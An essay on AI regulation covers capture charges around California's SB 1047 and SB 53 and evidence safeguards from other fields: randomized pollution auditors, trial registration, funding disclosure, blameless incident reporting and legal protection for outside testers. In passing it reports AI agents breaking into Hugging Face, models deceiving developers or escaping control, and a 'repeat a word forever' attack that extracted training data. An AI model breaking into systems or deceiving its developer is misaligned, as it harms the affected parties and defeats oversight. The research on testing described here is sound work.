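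The two sponsors dropped the ballot campaign before a public vote and took their proposal to the legislature, where other groups could try to change it. That chance mattered because the sponsors' deal had removed a source of scrutiny. While their measures were competing, each sponsor had a reason to expose the weaknesses in the other's. Once they backed the same text, neither gained from pointing out what was missing, so that job fell to groups with less money.

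### Two opposite charges of capture

David Sacks of the White House accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", a charge that Amodei answered in October 2025. On this view, the company exaggerates the risk of catastrophe to get rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued nearly the opposite in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), saying that companies can use "AI safety" to avoid binding rules. In their account, companies that develop their own tests and methods for shaping how models behave encourage regulators to rely on voluntary standards that the industry controls.

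To apply Carpenter's standard for proving capture, suppose the public interest is to make catastrophes less likely without needlessly keeping out new competitors.

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is weak. Anthropic did act to change policy, but most of the changes it requested to SB 1047 in 2024 would have cut costs for every developer the bill covered. That bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. However, the trade group Chamber of Progress argued that the first draft of SB 1047 would entrench the biggest developers by treating models built on existing ones more leniently than new ones. Anthropic may also have gained a small advantage from laws requiring safety plans because it already had one, but OpenAI and Google had them too, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Amodei says he read economic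 theory on capture at the time and decided that critics were misapplying it to AI. He is not a neutral judge, but the texts mostly support him on this point.

The second charge has better evidence. Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that the state "should not prescribe or enforce" the content of safety plans, and SB 53 lets each company choose its own. The federal draft would have kept the Commerce Department from setting standards. These documents show intent and action, and the laws moved in the direction the company wanted. But Yew and Judge describe what safety practices can do for a company, and don't measure how often those practices have replaced a stricter rule. Anthropic could also have opposed SB 53 if it only wanted to avoid binding rules.

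It is hard to tell whether policy moved away from the public interest. Anthropic defended itself in 2024 by arguing that nobody knew yet which precautions worked. It had found many ambiguities when it first applied its own safety plan to a product, and a state agency might have written bad rules into law. This was a good argument for flexibility at the time, but it has since weakened. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the incident fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting, and Mowshowitz cites the break-in as a reason to reconsider the thresholds. A law that doesn't require companies to report such an incident is probably too narrow, but this doesn't prove that SB 1047 would have prevented it. The case for regulatory capture is therefore incomplete. The evidence that companies weakened the rules is much stronger than the evidence that they used them against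 small rivals.

The same standard applies to advocacy groups. The sponsors of SB 1047 openly intended to change policy, and they got the bill through the legislature. Critics who call this capture by a special interest would also have to show that the bill would have left the public worse off.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out other harms

In August 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, complained to Wiener that SB 1047 focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Many researchers who study present harms also worry that talk of catastrophe distracts people from those harms.

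Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a favorable analysis later. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits, then said how concerned they were about various risks.

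The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. But participants read a few headlines once, so the study doesn't rule out that years of news coverage might change what people think about.

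A legislative committee with time for ten bills has to drop one if it adds another, whereas survey participants can call every risk very serious. Lobbyists and advocacy groups also compete for meetings with the same few staff members who understand AI. Legislators could therefore neglect discrimination even if they and their voters were as worried about it as ever.

There is some reason to doubt that SB 1047 displaced bills on present harms in California. In the month before he vetoed it, Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI, including several on deepfakes. The legislature also passed the doctors' bill on health insurers that year, and in 2025 Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots as well as SB 53. Nobody knows how many bills on present harms would have passed without SB 1047, and California's legislature has more staff than most, so other states may differ. Researchers could measure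 how much hearing time committees gave to hiring software and other present harms before and after a bill on catastrophic risk was introduced, and compare the change with states that had no such bill.

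## What makes evidence from interested parties more reliable

Legislators will keep getting most of their evidence about AI from companies, professions and campaigners, because few other people have any. Regulators of factories, medicines and aircraft have long relied on interested parties too, and researchers have tested several of the safeguards these regulators use. Some safeguards work much better than others, and AI companies have mostly adopted the weaker ones.

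### Auditors the company can't choose

In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a company's products or practices. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports problems may lose a client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution.

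Gujarat's rules were already strict on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees, had to renew their certification every two years and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years running. The state could bar them for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

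The researchers and the state regulator put a random half of 473 plants under a new system:

1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
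4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at some of the plants still under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely put a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false readings by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings.

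Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from better firms signing up. Plants under the new system also polluted less, and the dirtiest made the biggest cuts, although the share of readings within the limits hardly rose.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all four at once. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison wasn't randomized. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring an auditor business even if some audits were rechecked.

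Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and double-checking in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that software now picks the auditor and plants pay a fixed cost. J-PAL is a research network that promotes randomized trials, so it has a stake in accounts like this one. It gives no figures for the accuracy of audits since the change.

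The six AI companies that signed the White House accord each promised to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and the published commitments do not assign either task to anyone else.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | The AI companies' promise |
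|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | Apparently the company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a flat rate | Apparently the company |
| What the auditor checks against | Legal limits | Legal limits | Not stated; the companies' own minimum standards are due by January 31, 2027 |
| Who rechecks the auditor | Hardly anyone | Independent engineers | No one named |

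The promise looks much more like the system that failed. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that it also sets no date for the auditors to finish. Concern for reputation may not keep the auditors honest, even if OpenAI or Google hires a firm much better known than Gujarat's pollution auditors were. It did not keep credit rating agencies honest. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

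The White House task force could copy most of the Gujarat design by collecting a fee from all six companies, paying evaluators a flat rate and having a second evaluator repeat a fifth of the tests on the same version of the model. Repeating tests should be easier than it was in Gujarat, because a stored model doesn't change between tests the way smoke does. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because few organizations can evaluate the most advanced models, and companies would object to sharing secrets with evaluators they hadn't vetted. New York City's law on hiring software has the same weakness as the accord, since employers choose and pay their own bias auditors.

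### Choosing the main result in advance

A researcher who measures ten outcomes can publish only the one that looks best. Registration is meant to prevent this. Before seeing any results, researchers publicly record what they will measure and which outcome will decide whether a treatment worked.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onward. None of the earlier trials were registered in advance, while all of the later ones were.

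The later trials' other outcomes are the best evidence that registration mattered. Twelve of the 25 trials found a benefit on some heart-related outcome besides the main one. If the researchers had been free to call that the main outcome afterward, 12 to 14 of the trials (48 to 56 percent) could have reported success, which is close to the rate before 2000.

However, all of the later trials and none of the early ones were registered, so other changes around 2000 could also explain the drop. Ordinary heart care improved, so a new treatment had less benefit to add. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas outside scientists had initiated most of the early ones.

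The later trials also tended to measure outcomes that are harder to improve. In Kaplan and Irvin's lists, about 16 of the 30 early trials had a main outcome such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with four of the 25 later ones. The rest mostly counted deaths, strokes or heart attacks, and a drug can lower blood pressure without preventing any of those. But the change in outcomes can't be the whole explanation, because even among the trials that counted deaths and similar events, the share finding a benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

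Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish a cause. The 8 percent figure also isn't typical of large trials in general. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials, or 28 percent, favored the treatment on the main outcome.

Companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later heart trials, and 21 of those 23 found no benefit. A trial with an interested sponsor can therefore still be reliable if the researchers commit to a main outcome and a public institute helps to run it.

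Some researchers who study AI register their study plans, as Hoes and Gilardi did for their experiments on headlines about catastrophe. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires AI companies to do this for their safety tests. The safety plans that these laws require are the nearest equivalent, because a company can state in its plan what precautions it would take if a test gave certain results. But the company can change the plan, and SB 53 only requires it to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

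Before a company ran a safety test, a registry could record the questions, the scoring rule and the version of the model. The questions could stay sealed until after the test so that no one trained a model on them. The registry would also list tests whose results were never published. In Dye's model of disclosure, companies can hide bad results because outsiders don't know whether a company has any results to report, and registering the test would remove that doubt.

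Registration would still be easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A drug company can't secretly run a large trial before registering it, because such a trial needs thousands of patients and many hospitals. An AI company could run its test in an afternoon, look at the score and then decide whether to register. An outside evaluator could prevent this by writing new questions after the company registers its scoring rule.

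### Telling readers who paid

Disclosing funding is cheaper than either of these safeguards and far more common. It relies on readers to adjust correctly for a conflict of interest once they know about it.

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested how doctors adjust for who funded a trial. According to NEJM Clinician, they gave 269 American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied the quality of the methods and whether the summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health or no funder. The doctors recognized good methods and trusted them more. But whatever the quality of the trial, they had less confidence in it and were less willing to prescribe the drug if a company had funded the trial.

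Kesselheim and colleagues were troubled that doctors discounted company-funded trials even when they were rigorous. They wrote that a trial's rigor, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility" (quoted by the Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). But the doctors may have been reasoning well. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that a reader can't see withheld data, unpublished trials or a ghostwriter. If these are more common in company-funded work, some discount is rational even for a trial that looks rigorous. The Cochrane review of drug studies supports this. It found that sponsored studies reported more favorable results even though they did as well as others on most checks for bias.

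Nobody knows how large the discount should be, and the disclosure itself gives no guidance. (Three of the nine researchers disclosed payments from drug companies or the industry's trade association. By the standard their doctors applied, this should count against the study, although its finding hardly flatters the industry.)

Other readers showed no sign of adjusting for disclosed conflicts of interest. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*, ran a randomized trial at a medical journal with 838 reviewers and 1,480 real manuscripts. Reviewers who saw the authors' disclosures gave an average quality score of 2.74 out of 5, and those who didn't gave 2.70. Disclosure didn't lower scores even for manuscripts with declared conflicts, although the reviewers believed they could correct for conflicts they knew about. A randomized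 trial among general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, also found no evidence that this information had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions.

The settings may explain some of the difference. The doctors in Kesselheim's study read only a short summary, where the funder stood out, while the journal's reviewers had a whole paper to judge. The company-funded summaries also disclosed the lead author's financial ties to the company, so the doctors may have been reacting to the author more than to the funding.

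Disclosure has spread in AI research, but its quality is poor. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, has asked authors to declare their funding and competing interests since 2020, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found undeclared ties to technology companies in many papers on social media. Disclosure is more useful to people who study a whole literature than to someone reading a single paper. For example, Tran and colleagues describe a study by Hemmerich and others of comments on US tobacco rules, which found that opponents of the rules relied more than supporters did on sources with conflicts of interest. Researchers can make such a comparison only if someone has recorded the conflicts.

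### Reports without punishment

Nobody can repeat an accident to study it, so a record of incidents depends on the people involved being willing to report them. Aviation encourages reporting by protecting the people who do it. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a hilltop in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly hit the same hill on the same approach. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the crew that crashed never received the warning.

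The United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation safety in 1976. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which can't punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though this doesn't apply to accidents or crimes.

Denmark provides a rough test of such protection. A 2001 law made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and shielded them from punishment for honest mistakes, while penalizing those who failed to report. Reports to the Danish air traffic service rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year under the law, according to the aviation industry's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Flying can't have become 65 times as dangerous, so controllers must have been reporting incidents that would previously have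 gone unreported. Because the law introduced the duty to report and the protection together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

McGregor wants AI to have the same "blameless" culture. But aviation's protection covers individual pilots and controllers, and passengers can still sue the airline. Pilots also have a strong personal reason to report a danger, because they are on the plane. The closest equivalent in AI would protect an engineer who reported that a chatbot had harmed someone, but wouldn't protect the company from the victim's lawsuit. Protecting employees would therefore solve only part of the problem, because companies that fear lawsuits would still have a reason not to keep records.

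Existing laws on AI rely on duties more than protection, and they cover a small part of the harm:

| | What a company has to report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment | For high-risk systems, 15 days at most, and less for deaths and the worst disruptions. For the most powerful general-purpose models, "without undue delay" | Reports go to authorities, who have no general duty to publish them |
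| California's SB 53 | Mainly harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries after a model is stolen or escapes control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Reports are exempt from public records requests. The state publishes an anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
| H.R. 9333 (proposed) | Incidents of many kinds, from vulnerabilities to catastrophes, which the bill seeks to define | Reporting would start as voluntary | A path toward federal reporting, with details to be settled |

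The European list is broad, but it doesn't apply to all AI. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed delaying them. California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers and wouldn't cover most injuries to individual users. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to kill himself, the company might have to report it to European authorities but probably wouldn't have to report it under SB 53.

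Outsiders can't yet tell how many reports companies have filed in California, because the state's first summary isn't due until 2027. One of the few publicly known filings is OpenAI's notice to European authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. McGregor says governments still lack the infrastructure to collect, analyze and share such reports on a large scale.

California's 2025 law on companion chatbots comes closer to covering ordinary harms. From July 2027, operators have to report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. But an operator whose chatbot failed to notice suicidal users would report fewer referrals than one whose chatbot noticed them and responded well.

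Political caution is part of why McGregor advises governments to begin with attacks and other security incidents. He notes that US safety officials had to fight for the power to publish data on hazardous consumer products, and that this power is still contested. A modest system that passes might also be better than an ambitious bill that fails in committee.

This plan disadvantages people whom AI hurts without any attacker. A hiring tool that rejects qualified older applicants may be working as its designers intended, so it doesn't fit naturally in a catalog of vulnerabilities. McGregor himself has written, with Kathrin Grosse, that security specialists and general safety specialists have different methods and priorities, and that forcing one group's norms on the other slows adoption. A system built around security could therefore be hard to extend to such cases later.

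The political obstacle may also be smaller than he suggests. Drug companies have to report serious side effects, and online companies have to report child sexual abuse material, even though both kinds of report can embarrass them. A government could start by requiring reports of security incidents and, on a separate form, of deaths and serious injuries. This would still miss discrimination and other harms that victims don't notice. Surveys and audits would be better at finding those.

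### Protection and money for outside testers

Many AI companies' terms of service forbid attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards, so a tester may lose their account or, in principle, be sued. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. They also proposed that companies accept reports of all kinds of flaws, such as bias and dangerous advice, as well as security holes. Testers would use a standard form, and a center would send each report to every affected company, because a trick that works on one model often works on others.

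McGregor co-wrote the proposal for legal protection with others who include employees of HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programs for a fee. Evidence that such protection would bring in more reports comes mostly from computer security. In a 2016 survey for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, 60 percent of security researchers said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. Researchers' statements about what they might do are weaker evidence than a comparison of companies that do and don't offer protection. That comparison would be fairly easy to make in AI if some companies adopted the proposal before others.

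In 2023, outside researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind, asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever, and it eventually printed passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Google competes with OpenAI, and Gentzkow and Kamenica's model would lead us to expect this kind of exposure by a rival. A graduate student without a large employer's lawyers might have been more cautious.

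Several large AI companies promise not to sue people who follow their rules when looking for security holes, but people who look for other harms have less protection. Companies also cannot remove the legal risk from some tests. For example, checking whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material could itself be a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed to let authorized testers do this legally.

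Testers need funding as well as legal protection. Groups that evaluate advanced models get their money from AI companies, donors or governments, and each source has drawbacks. An evaluator that depends on company fees has the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old pollution auditors, who were paid by the plants they audited. Donors concerned about catastrophe may fund tests for bioweapons advice but not for bad medical advice. Britain's AI Security Institute is publicly funded, but it needs companies' consent to examine models before release.

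METR took no payment when its researchers investigated agents at OpenAI, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest. But evaluators also need access, and a company can refuse to show its next model to an evaluator whose last report was embarrassing. An evaluator that takes no fees may therefore still feel pressure to soften its criticism. A law could reduce that pressure by guaranteeing evaluators access for a fixed number of years, even if their reports are harsh.

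### One claim about a chatbot

To see how much these safeguards could change, consider a hypothetical company that announces, without lying, that its chatbot gave a harmful reply in only 0.2 percent of conversations about self-harm. Its staff used a filter to find such conversations, drew 10,000 of them at random and counted 20 harmful replies.

The company's staff had tried two definitions of "harmful". One covered only instructions for self-harm, and the other also covered replies that encouraged it. The company published the count for the narrower definition, which left out 80 cases. If it had registered the broader definition before looking at the data, it would have had to report 100 cases, or 1 percent.

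The company had also hired the reviewers who read the conversations, and they counted doubtful replies as harmless. Suppose a second team, assigned and paid by someone else, rereads a random 2,000 of the 10,000 conversations. Using the same broader definition, it finds 30 harmful replies, compared with the first team's 20 in those conversations. Applying this result to the whole sample raises the rate to 1.5 percent.

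Then some outside testers, protected from lawsuits, discover that the chatbot responds worse to teenagers' slang for self-harm. The filter had missed conversations that used such slang. An evaluator with access to the logs finds that these make up a fifth of all conversations about self-harm, and that 4 percent of them contain a harmful reply:

**0.8 × 1.5 percent + 0.2 × 4 percent = 2 percent**

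The rate is now ten times what the company announced. If a million people a month had one such conversation each, 20,000 of them would get a harmful reply instead of 2,000.

Disclosing that the company paid for the study might have made a reader doubt the 0.2 percent, but it would not have changed any of these figures or led the reader to guess 2 percent. Incident reports would not have corrected the rate either, but they could have revealed that three of the users ended up in hospital, and a description of those conversations might have helped someone find the slang sooner.

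The same safeguards could lower a campaign group's figure. Suppose a group announces that the chatbot answered 40 percent of its test questions harmfully, but a registry shows that the group had planned to report on 500 questions and published results for only the worst 60. If 24 of those 60 answers were harmful, and only 16 of the other 440 were, the rate for the full test would be 8 percent.
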